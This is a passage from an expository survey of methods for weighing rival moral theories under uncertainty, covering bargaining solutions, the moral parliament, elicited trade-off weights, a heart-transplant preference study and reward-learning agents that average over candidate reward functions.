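There are several natural choices for the disagreement point. The *anti-utopia point* combines the worst score on each candidate, either over all the options or over only those on the Pareto frontier, and may not match any available option. The *random dictator* point is a lottery that selects the option each candidate ranks highest with probability equal to our credence in that candidate. The disagreement point could also come from outside the problem, such as the outcome of doing nothing.

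For the agent with R and W, the random dictator chooses A with probability 0.4 and D with probability 0.6, for expected scores of 8 on R and 36 on W. No single option does at least that well on both, and even C, the obvious compromise, scores only 24 on W. But some lotteries between C and D beat the random dictator on both R and W. The Nash solution is to choose D with probability 0.413 and C otherwise.

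The table shows how much the result changes. For the third row, suppose doing nothing would score 10 on R and 0 on W.

| Disagreement point | R | W | Nash solution | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2 | -140 | B with probability 0.733, otherwise A | 0.167 |
| Worst scores, all options | 0 | -140 | B | 0.178 |
| Doing nothing | 10 | 0 | C | 0.313 |
| Worst scores, Pareto frontier | 0 | 0 | D with probability 0.333, otherwise C | 0.417 |
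| Random dictator | 8 | 36 | D with probability 0.413, otherwise C | 0.417 |

Every row uses the same credences and scores. By choosing the disagreement point, the agent can move the result along most of the frontier, as it could before by choosing the unit of W. An agent who could not say how welfare compares with commitments now has to specify what would happen if a hypothetical negotiation failed.

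E regains its influence in the same way. Under Nash's fourth axiom, removing an unchosen option changes nothing, provided the disagreement point stays the same. If the disagreement point is the worst score on each candidate over all options, removing E raises W's worst score from -140 to 0, and the solution changes from B to a lottery between C and D. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as a reason to use only the Pareto frontier. They also concede that one could compute a range or a variance over the frontier alone, so bargaining has no advantage here.

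### The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975. They dropped Nash's fourth axiom, to which critics had already objected on the grounds that a bargainer's best attainable result affects what that bargainer can reasonably hope for. Their rule finds the largest gain each bargainer could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point, then picks the point on the frontier where both get the same fraction of their largest gain.

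With E as the disagreement point, R could gain at most 18 and W at most 195.2. The rule gives each about 81 per cent of its maximum gain, through a nearly even lottery between B and C. Rescaling a candidate doesn't change these fractions, an advantage the rule shares with Nash's. The rule resembles range normalization, with the disagreement point as 0 and the best attainable score as 1, but it equalizes the two rescaled scores instead of maximizing their sum. In this basic form it ignores credences. It also needs a disagreement point. If that point is the random dictator, the rule selects D with probability 0.4 and C otherwise.

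### Dividing a fortune

Kaczmarek and colleagues derive a disagreement point from an intuition about charity. In their example, Jane wants to give away her fortune but is unsure which of two moral theories is right. One favours deworming pills for children abroad, and the other favours local soup kitchens. Many people would split the money in proportion to their credences, and some large philanthropic funders appear to do something similar. Maximising a weighted sum of the two theories' values would rarely lead to such a split. If each dollar does a fixed amount of good according to each theory, this method gives all the money to the charity with the higher weighted value per dollar.

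*Moral Marketplace Theory* gives each theory's representative a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. If the representatives can't agree, each spends their own share as they like. They make a deal only when it benefits both, and the Nash solution determines which deal. Its exponents are equal because the shares already reflect the credences.

In the deworming case the representatives have nothing to trade, so Jane splits her money. In another case, she is equally torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anybody is bad. If each representative spent half the money, one would fund a charity promoting fertility and the other a charity promoting contraception, and the two charities would undo each other's work. Malaria nets do some good on both theories. Suppose that, on each theory, giving the whole fortune to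 the favoured charity scores 10, giving it to the opposing charity scores -10 and giving it to malaria nets scores 3. Splitting the fortune between the two opposing charities then scores 0 on both theories, so the representatives agree to give it all to nets instead.

When the agent can't divide a choice, each representative instead gets a lottery ticket whose chance of deciding the choice equals the agent's credence in that representative's theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate this with a flooding quarry, where 10 giraffes are in one shaft and 20 canaries are in another. Of two equally credible theories, one counts all the animals equally and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Saving the canaries scores 20 on the first theory and 5 on the second, and saving the giraffes scores 10 on both. A third option, which saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, scores 18 and 9. A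 coin toss between the first two options has expected scores of 15 and 7.5, so both representatives prefer the third option to the coin toss, although neither ranks it first.

The tickets don't always lead to a definite choice. Suppose an agent has 10 per cent credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90 per cent in a theory that forbids it. No deal is possible, so the agent pushes him with 10 per cent probability. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether this is acceptable. In an alternative version, the agent takes whichever option the bargain makes most probable, and so leaves the man alone. In the running example, the marketplace leads to D with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.6, so under the alternative version the agent chooses C.

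### Coins and compromises

The wish to split a donation might seem to favour bargaining in general. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider James, who is unsure whether to fund work on poverty or on animal welfare. One moral theory favours the poverty work and the other favours the animal welfare work, and on both theories each dollar does a fixed amount of good. Suppose James has credence p in the first theory, and the disagreement point is the worst score on each theory. The Nash solution then gives poverty work the share t of the money that maximises t^p × (1 − t)^(1−p), which is t = p.

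But t could equally be the probability that poverty work gets the whole budget. Tossing a weighted coin for the budget has the same expected score on each theory as dividing it, so the Nash rule ranks the two options equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin. If those people wouldn't be, the Nash rule does not capture what attracts them to splitting.

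The same feature makes the rule averse to risk about which theory is right, but not to risk about the facts. Maximizing the product is equivalent to maximizing the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains, which rise more slowly as the gains grow. With equal credences and a disagreement point of 0 on both theories, expected gains of 1.5 and 1.5 have a product of 1.5, while gains of 2 and 1 have a product of about 1.41, so the rule ranks the even pair higher. But the rule averages over factual uncertainty before taking the logarithm, so an option that will turn out either wonderful or terrible by every theory's standards can count as a safe compromise.

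The rule therefore also violates independence, an axiom that Harsanyi's theorem relies on. Two options can have equal products while a coin toss between them has a larger product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not treat this violation as an objection in itself, since any real alternative to a weighted sum must give up one of the theorem's axioms.

### Jenny's two decisions

They put more emphasis on the problem of how to divide up decisions. In one example, Jenny can kill one person or let two die. She also has $1 million to donate, either to support homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. Her credence is split equally between total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory.

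| Combination | Utilitarianism | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | -10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | -9 | -9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | -10 | 10 |

If Jenny considers the decisions one at a time, with the worst scores as the disagreement point, the Nash rule selects a fair coin toss for each, giving a total expected score of 0 on both theories. If she considers them together, with the worst scores on the Pareto frontier as the disagreement point, the rule selects letting two die and reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories. This combination includes each theory's preferred option in the decision that has higher stakes according to that theory.

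The joint answer is clearly better, but nobody can consider all the decisions of a lifetime at once, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any smaller grouping is arbitrary. A weighted sum with a fixed exchange rate avoids this problem. With any rate between 1/19 and 19, it gives the better answer whether or not Jenny groups the decisions. But the rate must stay fixed, because if she normalized the theories' ranges separately for each decision, both would end in a tie. The objection therefore also applies to narrow normalization.

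Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that there is a natural grouping, because an agent's options are the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can decide on any of the four combinations. This makes the grouping less arbitrary, but the rule's result still depends on timing. If she learned about the money only after the emergency, the rule would treat the decisions separately, and she could end up with the combination that scores -9 on both theories.

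### A veto for a tiny credence

Since rescaling has no effect, multiplying all of a theory's stakes by a million doesn't increase its influence under the Nash rule. This gives the rule some protection against domination by a theory with tiny credence, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the protection is incomplete.

Suppose an agent has 99 per cent credence in a theory that scores option X at 1 and option Y at 0, and 1 per cent credence in a theory that scores them the other way round. If the disagreement point scores 0 on both theories, the rule gives Y a probability of only 1 per cent. But if it scores -100 on the first theory and 0 on the second, the rule chooses Y with certainty. Moving from X to Y cuts the first theory's gain over the disagreement point from 101 to 100, about 1 per cent, while it raises the second theory's gain from 0 to 1. The first theory's representative is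 in a weak bargaining position, despite the agent's confidence in the theory, because they would lose so much if bargaining broke down.

A candidate can also block results that it ranks below the disagreement point. R gives D a score of 0 and E a score of 2, so if E is the disagreement point, R's representative would rather accept the disaster than agree to D for certain. Even if the agent's credence in R falls to 1 per cent, the solution gives C a probability of about 19 per cent, and C keeps at least 13 per cent however small the credence becomes. If the disagreement point is instead the worst scores on the frontier, a credence of 1 per cent in R gives C a probability of less than 2 per cent.

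In the 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the Nash approach inferior to at least one version of the weighted sum. In the published version, as Kaczmarek and colleagues quote it, they find the approach neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior. The disagreement point seems to be the more basic difficulty, since both E's influence and the strength of a minority's veto depend on it.

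### A parliament of theories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested a looser analogy in a 2009 blog post, *Moral Uncertainty – Towards a Solution?*. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain, trade support across issues and vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides. Someone with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but give part of their income to research on threats to human survival. Bostrom presented the model as a metaphor, and he and Toby Ord did not think it was exactly right.

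With ordinary majority voting, the egoist delegates could ignore the others. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that the parliament will choose each option with a probability equal to its share of the votes, which makes even a small bloc worth bargaining with. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, so the agent never has to act on a less popular option chosen by chance.

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) develop this version and call it *proportional chances voting*. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates may exchange votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options or agree on a compromise.

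In their main example, Kira is choosing what to have for dinner. She has 40 per cent credence in a theory on which only human welfare matters, 30 per cent in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 per cent in one that counts all animals, and 20 per cent in one that forbids eating pork. Her most probable theory favours pork pie, while linguine with clams is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50 per cent. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it and many strongly object to one of the other dishes. This prediction is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the parliament's rules.

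For the agent with R and W, if the delegates reach no deal, R's 40 vote for A and W's 60 vote for D, which gives the random dictator's expected scores of 8 for R and 36 for W. Compared with that outcome, a mixture of C and D is at least as good for R's delegates if D's probability is at most 7/15, and for W's delegates if it is at least 1/3. Both sides would therefore accept any probability from 1/3 to 7/15. Within that range, R's delegates want the lowest probability and W's want the highest. The parliament's rules don't determine which probability they will agree on, so a further rule, such as Nash's, would be needed to select one.

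Bostrom's trick does not solve this cleanly. If the delegates carry out their deal by dividing their votes, C receives between 53 and 67 per cent of them and wins. The agent then does C for certain, which scores 24 on W. W's delegates expected at least 36 from the deal, and without it their majority would have secured D, which scores 60. They accepted the deal because they believed the outcome would be drawn by lot, but no draw takes place. If the delegates instead vote on the lottery itself, they all support it, but then the agent has to draw lots after all, and the rules do not specify the probability.

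Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament is better than a weighted sum at finding compromises. Suppose two theories score one option at 10 and 0, another at 0 and 10, and a third at 4 and 4. A weighted sum never chooses the third option, because one of the extremes always has a higher total, even though many people would feel that both extremes are unacceptable.

Proportional chances voting wouldn't choose the compromise either, if the delegates judge lotteries by their expected scores. With equal credences, a vote without a deal gives each side an expected score of 5, more than the 4 it would get from the compromise. With unequal credences, one side expects more than 5 and refuses the compromise. If the compromise instead scored 6 for each side, both would accept it at equal credences. A weighted sum would also choose it when the weights are equal, but would switch to an extreme once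 one weight is more than one and a half times the other.

Newberry and Ord acknowledge that their parliament can produce the same cycles as majority voting. When it makes decisions one at a time, it can also approve a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another available series, as could happen with Jenny's coin tosses. A single session covering a person's whole life would avoid this, but nobody could work out the result. They add that political theorists have not agreed on a design for a real parliament to copy, and that fully specifying the moral version may be about as hard as finding the ideal form of government.

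The moral parliament can also describe the rival methods. My Favourite Theory gives all the power to the largest party. A weighted sum is range voting without deals or tactical votes, and the choice of normalization becomes a rule about which scores delegates may give. This makes the methods easier to compare, but choosing the weights then becomes a matter of choosing the parliament's rules of procedure.

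### Running the parliament on a computer

Rethink Priorities, a research organization that advises donors, built the *Moral Parliament Tool*, which lets users try different procedures on the same delegates. The tool describes each worldview by the importance it places on things like animals, future people, pleasure, justice and avoiding risk. It describes 19 hypothetical charitable projects by whom they help, how much good they would do and how likely they are to succeed. It uses these descriptions to calculate each worldview's score for each project, and the user chooses how to combine the scores.

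The researchers built a parliament to resemble the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. Using a 2019 survey, they gave two thirds of the seats to utilitarians of various kinds. They then asked how the parliament would divide a budget among nine projects in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophe prevention.

| Procedure | Where the money goes |
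|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Preventing global catastrophes |
| Credence-weighted sum | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Spread across all three areas |
| Nash bargaining and Moral Marketplace | Spread most widely |

Part of the spread comes from an assumption that extra money does less and less good within a project, but Rethink Priorities reports the same general pattern without it. The figures for individual projects are less reliable, because the researchers found it hard to agree on them and designed the projects to bring out differences between worldviews rather than to describe real charities.

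They also tested a fictional fund that campaigns for laws against existential threats. Multiplying the good it would do by ten made it a favourite under both the weighted sum and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting. The Nash result doesn't change when all of a worldview's scores are multiplied by the same number, as in a change of units, but multiplying one project's benefits changes how that project compares with the others.

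Rethink Priorities has since applied the tool to hypothetical public-health projects of roughly equal scale, so that differences in the results would reflect values rather than project size. In a later essay, Rethink Priorities argues that different methods of combining theories give profoundly different results even when applied to the same beliefs and facts. It suggests that for someone who gives a little credence to each of many moral theories, the choice of method may matter more than the choice among the theories.

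## Reading the weights off someone's trade-offs

The agent could ask a judge which trade-offs seem right and infer the weights from the answers, instead of computing the weights from the scores or an imaginary negotiation. The judge might be the agent itself, an expert or a member of the public.

Suppose the judge finds B and C equally good. Then 18 + 12λ = 15 + 24λ, so the exchange rate λ is 1/4. At that rate B and C both total 21, A totals 20, D 15 and E -33, so this one answer ranks all five options. The unit of W no longer matters. If the agent divides W's scores by ten, the same answer gives a rate of 2.5 and every total stays the same. Removing E or listing copies of C doesn't change the rate either, unless it changes how the judge compares B and C.

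With n candidates, an indifference between options p and q gives the equation

w₁(V₁(p) − V₁(q)) + … + wₙ(Vₙ(p) − Vₙ(q)) = 0.

Only the ratios of the weights matter, so there are n − 1 unknowns. If none of the equations follows from the others, n − 1 such equations determine them. Further answers serve as a check on consistency. A judge who is indifferent between B and C has a rate of 1/4, so it would be inconsistent for that judge to prefer D to A, because D beats A only at rates above 1/3. A preference gives less information than an indifference. Preferring C to B shows only that the rate is above 1/4.

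### What the answers measure

The rate of 1/4 combines credence and value. For an agent with credence 0.6 in W, it means one unit of R is worth six units of W. But an agent with credence 0.2 in W who valued the two units equally would also be indifferent between B and C. The difference matters when an agent learns something that changes its credences. If the first agent's credence in W rises to 0.7, its exchange rate rises to about 0.39 and C becomes the only best option.

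Riedener separates the two with a pair of questions. In his example, someone believes that becoming a vegan would increase animal welfare by some amount and reduce human welfare by 60 per cent of that amount. On one theory human and animal welfare count equally, and on the other animal welfare counts half as much. The first question stipulates that each theory has a probability of one half. If the person then thinks it equally bad to cause a human death only if the first theory is true and to cause one only if the second is true, a human life has the same value on both. The second question uses the person's own credences. If risking two deaths in case the first theory is true seems as bad as risking one death in case the second is, the credences must be 1/3 and 2/3. The expected value of becoming a vegan is then

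1/3 × (1 − 0.6) + 2/3 × (0.5 − 0.6) = 1/15,

so it is better to become a vegan, even though the more probable theory says otherwise.

Riedener defines comparisons between theories in terms of which gambles are better under uncertainty, but he does not think consistency alone makes a set of judgments about these gambles correct. If it did, someone with a slight credence in a theory on which it is best for them to do as they please could give that theory enough weight to always decide what they should do, and this would not be a mistake.

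His account is *constructivist* because it takes the correct comparisons to be whatever a person would reach by following his norms of good reasoning. Besides simplicity, he suggests conservatism, which favours the smallest change of belief that accommodates new evidence, and coherence, which favours beliefs that support one another. Suppose someone who has always thought that only pleasure matters begins to suspect that lying and stealing are bad in themselves. Conservatism counts against treating these wrongs as so serious that the person's earlier judgements would have been wildly mistaken. The implications of coherence depend on how the person explains the possible mistake. If they think they may have idealized kindness because they received little of it as a child, they should suppose that they overrated it.

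Two people with the same theories and credences can therefore have different exchange rates, and both can be right. Riedener also expects many comparisons to be only rough. If the norms supported any rate between 0.2 and 0.35 for R and W, they would rule out A, D and E but leave the choice between B and C open.

A judge's answers also reveal the rate that Börgers and Choo study in their planner, whether or not the answers are correct. In the running example, moving one percentage point of probability from E to D adds 2 units of W. At a rate of 1/4, those 2 units are worth half a unit of R, the same amount of R lost by moving 2.5 percentage points from A to D. The planner's revealed rate is therefore 2.5 to 1, compared with 1.5 to 1 under equal ranges and the same credences.

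Harsanyi's axioms allow a planner to give less weight to someone whose tastes the planner considers bad, or more weight to an unusual minority to protect it. Börgers and Choo need their further axioms to exclude both. Weights inferred from a planner's behaviour can therefore reflect the planner's prejudices, and the method cannot separate these from considered judgements.

### Does the judge already have to know how to hedge?

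An agent wants weights so that it can decide how to hedge between R and W. But to say whether B and C are equally good under uncertainty, the judge must apparently already know how to hedge. Riedener's reply follows the statistician Leonard Savage, who thought decision theory helps people check their decisions for consistency and base complicated decisions on simpler ones. In the vegan example, the person's answers to two questions about deaths settle a question about diet that the person could not answer directly.

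The reply is convincing when the simple questions are easier, as they are in the vegan example, where both theories value human welfare and the person can imagine the same death under each. For R and W, a simple question might be how much pain under W would be as bad as one broken promise under R. Someone who cannot choose between B and C may have no answer to that either. Elicitation can make that person's existing views consistent, but it can't supply a view they lack.

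Sepielli raised a more technical version of the objection, that defining comparisons by gambles simply assumes that one should maximize expected value. Riedener answers that most of the substantive assumptions are in the axioms. Someone who accepts them could still claim that two theories have equal units but that one deserves twice the weight at the same credence. The definition would simply describe that theory's unit as worth twice as much. MacAskill objects that the definition reverses the order of explanation, since a gamble seems to be better because of how the values compare. Riedener replies that the two are the same fact, which may have further grounds, such as the norms of belief. He adds that MacAskill's objection presupposes an independent measure of how large the values are, which he doubts exists.

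### Weights from a judge who avoids imbalance

When a judge maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, the judge's choices reveal only the product of each weight and the unit of the utility it multiplies. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* shows that this limitation often disappears when the judge doesn't follow expected utility theory. The paper considers a society that totals its members' utilities under each weighting in a set of possible weightings and ranks lotteries by the lowest total. If the set contains every possible weighting, the lowest total is the utility of the worst-off person.

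Suppose the judge in the running example treats one unit of R as worth six units of W, and allows any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 on R, with the remainder on W. If an option's R score is more than a sixth of its W score, its total is lowest with a weight of 0.6 on W. In the original units, one unit of W is then worth 0.6/(0.4 × 6) = 1/4 of a unit of R. If the R score is less than a sixth of the W score, the total is lowest with a weight of 0.4 on W, and one unit of W is worth only 0.4/(0.6 × 6) = 1/9 of a unit of R.

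An observer who knew none of this could discover it by asking about enough lotteries. The judge gives up a unit of R for 4 units of W in one region and for 9 units in the other, and the boundary is the line R = W/6. The observer can work out the relative size of the units from the slope of that line, and then the range of weights from the two rates. A judge who maximizes a weighted sum has the same rate everywhere, so there is no boundary. A, B and C all lie in the first region, where the judge with two rates is also indifferent between B and C, so the observer could not distinguish the two kinds of judge from that answer alone.

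Mononen proves that the weights and units can be identified exactly when every shift of utility from one member to another changes society's total in some situation. With two members, any variation in the weights is enough. With more members, the weights must be able to vary in every direction. The weighted sum with fixed weights is thus a special case, but in practice it might be impossible to distinguish from a judge whose weights vary only slightly. If the weight on R ranged only from 0.49 to 0.51, the two exchange rates would differ by about 8 per cent, a smaller difference than most people's answers could be expected to reveal.

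However, a judge of this kind can violate independence by preferring a coin toss between two equally good options to either one. Mononen regards this as reasonable for a society that cares about fairness between its members. But an agent that accepts Harsanyi's axioms has to treat such a judge as mistaken. A judge who satisfies the axioms never reveals the unit separately from the weight.

### Just-noticeable differences

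Another possible unit is the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice. The economist Francis Edgeworth suggested in 1881 that this increase should count equally for everyone. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) develops this idea using an observation by the psychologist Duncan Luce. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, but after enough grains almost everyone can taste the difference. People are therefore indifferent between each cup and the next, but not between the first and the last. The number of noticeable steps between two outcomes measures how much better one is for that person.

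Under the main axiom, Consistency, society should prefer a change that affects only one person's goods exactly when that person does, and should be indifferent when the person can't notice it. Society also has a threshold, below which it treats two allocations as equally good. Consistency implies that an improvement exactly at one person's threshold for noticing is also exactly at society's threshold. One noticeable step must therefore add the same amount to the social total whoever receives it, so each person's weight is one divided by their threshold. But the theorem gives a weighted sum only when everyone's gains and losses are whole numbers of steps.

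Argenziano and Gilboa illustrate the idea with two colleagues who both want the only parking space next to their office. One of them uses a wheelchair. Parking further away would make the wheelchair user worse off by many noticeable steps and the other person by few or none, so the wheelchair user should get the space. In a harder case they describe, a wine connoisseur and a novice are to share a fine bottle and an ordinary one. The connoisseur notices far more of a difference between the bottles, but probably only from having drunk good wine before, and it seems unfair to reward that luck with more good wine.

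Moral theories do not perceive anything, so an agent would have to use the smallest differences that a judge can detect on each measure. If the judge could barely detect 1 unit of R and 4 units of W, the exchange rate with the agent's credences would be 1.5 × 1/4 = 0.375, and C would win. A better welfare survey might lower the threshold for W to 2 units, which would double the rate and change the choice to D. The agent would have learned nothing about the importance of welfare, so detection thresholds seem a poor basis for weighing theories, whatever their merits for people.

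Argenziano and Gilboa also point out that any competitive market outcome maximizes some weighted sum of the participants' utilities, so the outcome reveals the weights. Under their assumptions, the weights are proportional to wealth. If two people have the same logarithmic utility for money and end up with $900 and $100, the outcome maximizes a sum in which the richer person counts nine times as much. With equal weights, each would have $500. The market's weights reflect who started with more, and hardly anyone would use them to measure whose welfare matters.

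### Learning weights by asking questions

In *MORAL* (2022), Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues built a learning system that estimates weights from a judge's answers. The system first infers a reward function from each of several experts' behaviour. It then practises the task, and at intervals the judge compares two of its attempts. Each answer makes some weightings of the rewards more probable and others less, and the system trains on the average weighting. It selects pairs of attempts for which either answer would rule out many of the remaining weightings.

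Before asking any questions, Peschl and colleagues divide each inferred reward by the absolute value of the total that its own expert would earn, so every expert scores 1 or -1 by their own standard. The answers should in principle correct for a difference in units, but the system interprets them with the Bradley–Terry formula, which treats a large difference in score as a nearly certain preference. If one reward had enormous scores, a single answer, perhaps a careless one, could eliminate most of the possible weightings. So even a method that learns its weights benefits from a reasonable normalization at the start.

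In one simulated test, MORAL had 75 steps in which to rescue six people and operate a fire extinguisher. A program standing in for the judge preferred the attempt that saved more people and used time at the extinguisher to break ties. After 25 answers, MORAL saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 steps at the extinguisher. After 1,000 answers, a method that learned a single reward from comparisons alone saved 5.62 people and spent 12 steps at the extinguisher. MORAL had an advantage in this comparison because it was also given demonstrations and a ready-made reward for using the extinguisher.

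In another test, both experts avoided breaking vases, but the simulated judge then preferred attempts that broke more of them. The system still broke fewer vases as training went on. The method does not allow negative weights, so the judge's answers could not reverse a preference that both inferred rewards shared. The Pareto condition is meant to provide this protection, which depends on the inferred rewards being right where they agree.

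### Heart transplants

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) put such questions to real people in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. Earlier studies of organ allocation usually asked which of two patients should have priority, or which patient characteristics should count for more. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses means with ends. They asked people to compare the yearly results of two hypothetical allocation systems, and used a computer to find a policy that would produce the preferred results.

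Each comparison covered six objectives, including years of life gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list and the distance the hearts travel. The researchers scaled each objective from 0 to 1 for the calculations, but respondents saw ordinary units, such as years and deaths. They could choose either system or say the two were too close to call.

Five exact indifferences would determine the weights on six objectives, but people can't produce exact indifferences on request. The method therefore used each preference to discard the weightings that conflicted with it, and chose the next question to divide those that remained. The 26 respondents, who came from academic communities, needed between 17 and 74 questions, about 40 on average. The researchers excluded people who gave up early. The method assumes that each person's values form a weighted sum. Zilberstein and colleagues prove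 that without a restriction of this kind, the number of questions could grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

To test the assumption, they asked everyone ten more questions. The fitted weights predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers, or 80 per cent excluding those too close to call. Most errors were on pairs with similar totals. Three language models, which saw the earlier answers and the respondents' written explanations, predicted no better than the weighted sum.

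The researchers averaged the weights and trained a policy to maximize the resulting weighted sum. In a simulation based on US records from April to December 2019, they compared it with the current US policy and with a policy that always chose the patient expected to gain the most years of life.

| Objective | Average weight | Current policy | Most life years | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
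| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| Survival on the waiting list, one year | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles travelled per donor heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
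| Total, as a share of the best possible with hindsight | | 66% | 92% | 95% |

The trained policy did better than the current one on everything except distance. Most of that improvement did not require detailed weights, since maximizing life years alone achieved 92 per cent of the best possible total. With the detailed weights, the trained policy gave up about a tenth of a life year per donor compared with the policy that maximized life years, and raised the transplant rates of the two disadvantaged groups by 3.3 and 5.4 percentage points. The percentages in the last row measure how well each policy serves the respondents' average weights, but not whether those weights are right. Patients and surgeons might have given different weights, and the respondents themselves disagreed. The weight on biologically disadvantaged patients, who are harder to match with a donor, averaged 0.10 with a standard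 deviation of 0.16.

Averaging people's weights also brings back the problem of units. One person's answers determine only the ratios of that person's weights, so the researchers had to choose a common scale before combining them. They could make each person's weights add up to 1, or make the squares of the weights add up to 1, and this choice can change the average even when everyone's answers stay the same. Suppose one person cares only about life years and another cares equally about life years and waiting-list survival. On the first scale their weights are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so life years get 3 times as much weight as survival in the average. On the second they are (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), so life years get only 2.4 times as much.

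## Posterior probabilities as weights in reward-learning agents

In the heart transplant study, researchers wrote questions to reveal people's weights. A machine can also infer what people want from ordinary behaviour, such as the routes a driver takes. The behaviour usually fits several explanations, so the machine assigns a probability to each of several candidate value functions. Researchers in reward learning call the candidates *reward functions*, because they give a reward to each state or action, and call their probabilities given the evidence the *posterior*. A common design then maximizes expected reward, which is the average of the candidates' rewards weighted by the posterior.

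### Planning with the average reward function

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) describes an agent that watches an expert. The agent begins with a prior probability for every reward function and assumes that the expert usually takes actions that lead to a high total reward. Each action it observes makes some reward functions more probable and others less. Its goal is then to find a policy that loses as little as possible, on average, compared with the best policy for the true reward function.

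Ramachandran and Amir proved that the agent can find this policy by averaging the reward functions and planning for the average alone. Under a fixed policy, the expected number of visits to each state does not depend on the reward function. The expected total reward is found by multiplying each state's reward by its expected visits, discounted for delay, and adding the results. Averaging these totals over the reward functions therefore gives the same result as computing one total from the average rewards.

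With credences of 0.4 in R and 0.6 in W, the average function gives the credence-weighted totals from the first section, and D scores highest, with 36. The agent could also compare options by *regret*, the shortfall from the best option on the true function. C has a regret of 5 if R is right and 36 if W is right, for an average of 23.6. D has a regret of 20 if R is right and 0 if W is right, for an average of 8. Every option's expected score and expected regret add up to 44, so the option with the highest expected score always has the lowest expected regret. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same argument for policies.

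Some methods plan for the single most probable reward function instead, which is My Favourite Theory applied to machines. Ramachandran and Amir object that a posterior in these problems typically has several peaks, so the highest one represents it poorly. Averaging has a problem too. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the best policy for the average function may be inconsistent with anything the expert did. At an exchange rate of 0.3, for example, the average of R and W ranks C first, though an expert who followed R would choose A and one who followed W would choose D. This is a serious fault in a description of the expert, but less so in an agent that has to act without knowing which function is right, since C may be the compromise it needs.

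The posterior probabilities can therefore serve as the weights, but only once each reward function has a unit. A reward-learning agent treats W and W divided by ten as separate hypotheses, and they lead to different averages even though they rank all policies the same way. Ramachandran and Amir point out that one can multiply the rewards by a constant without changing the best policy, but when the agent averages over hypotheses, this holds only if the constant applies to every hypothesis rather than to W alone. Their simplest prior makes the reward in each state equally likely to lie anywhere between two limits, so choosing those limits partly fixes the scale before the agent sees any evidence.

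### How noisy choices supply a unit

People do not always choose the option they value more, and most reward-learning systems use these lapses to measure how much more they value it. The usual model is the Bradley–Terry formula with one extra number, β, for the person's *rationality*. The probability of preferring x to y is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(x) − V(y)))).

If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and if it is very large, they almost always pick the option with the higher score. If someone chooses x over y 73 per cent of the time, the product of β and the score difference is about 1. At 95 per cent, it is about 2.9. The choices determine only this product, so a product of 1 could come from a careful person who sees a difference of 1 or a careless person who sees a difference of 10.

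*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) estimates a person's weights on several rewards from pairwise choices, and removes the ambiguity by requiring the weights to add up to 1. This convention works for one person but does not show that two people's units are equal. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) finds the same ambiguity in the behaviour of competing players, and adds that a wrong assumption about their rationality biases the scale of the inferred rewards.

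A bias in scale matters only if it differs between hypotheses, as it does when they come from sources with different error rates. Suppose two supervisors each compare C with D many times. The first, whose values are R, chooses C 73 per cent of the time, and the second, whose values are W, chooses D 95 per cent of the time. The agent has credence 0.4 that R is right and 0.6 that W is. It can learn the shape of R and W from other comparisons, but their units depend on how consistent it assumes each supervisor is.

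| Second supervisor's rationality, relative to the first's | Exchange rate | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.85 | D |
| 5 times as high | 0.37 | C |
| 10 times as high | 0.185 | B |
| 15 times as high | 0.123 | A |

All four rows fit the supervisors' choices perfectly. Assuming that people are equally rational amounts to scaling their values so that their errors are equal, much as scaling by just-noticeable differences equalizes what people can perceive. This gives more weight to the values of people who answer more decisively, whether because the matter is important to them or because of their temperament.

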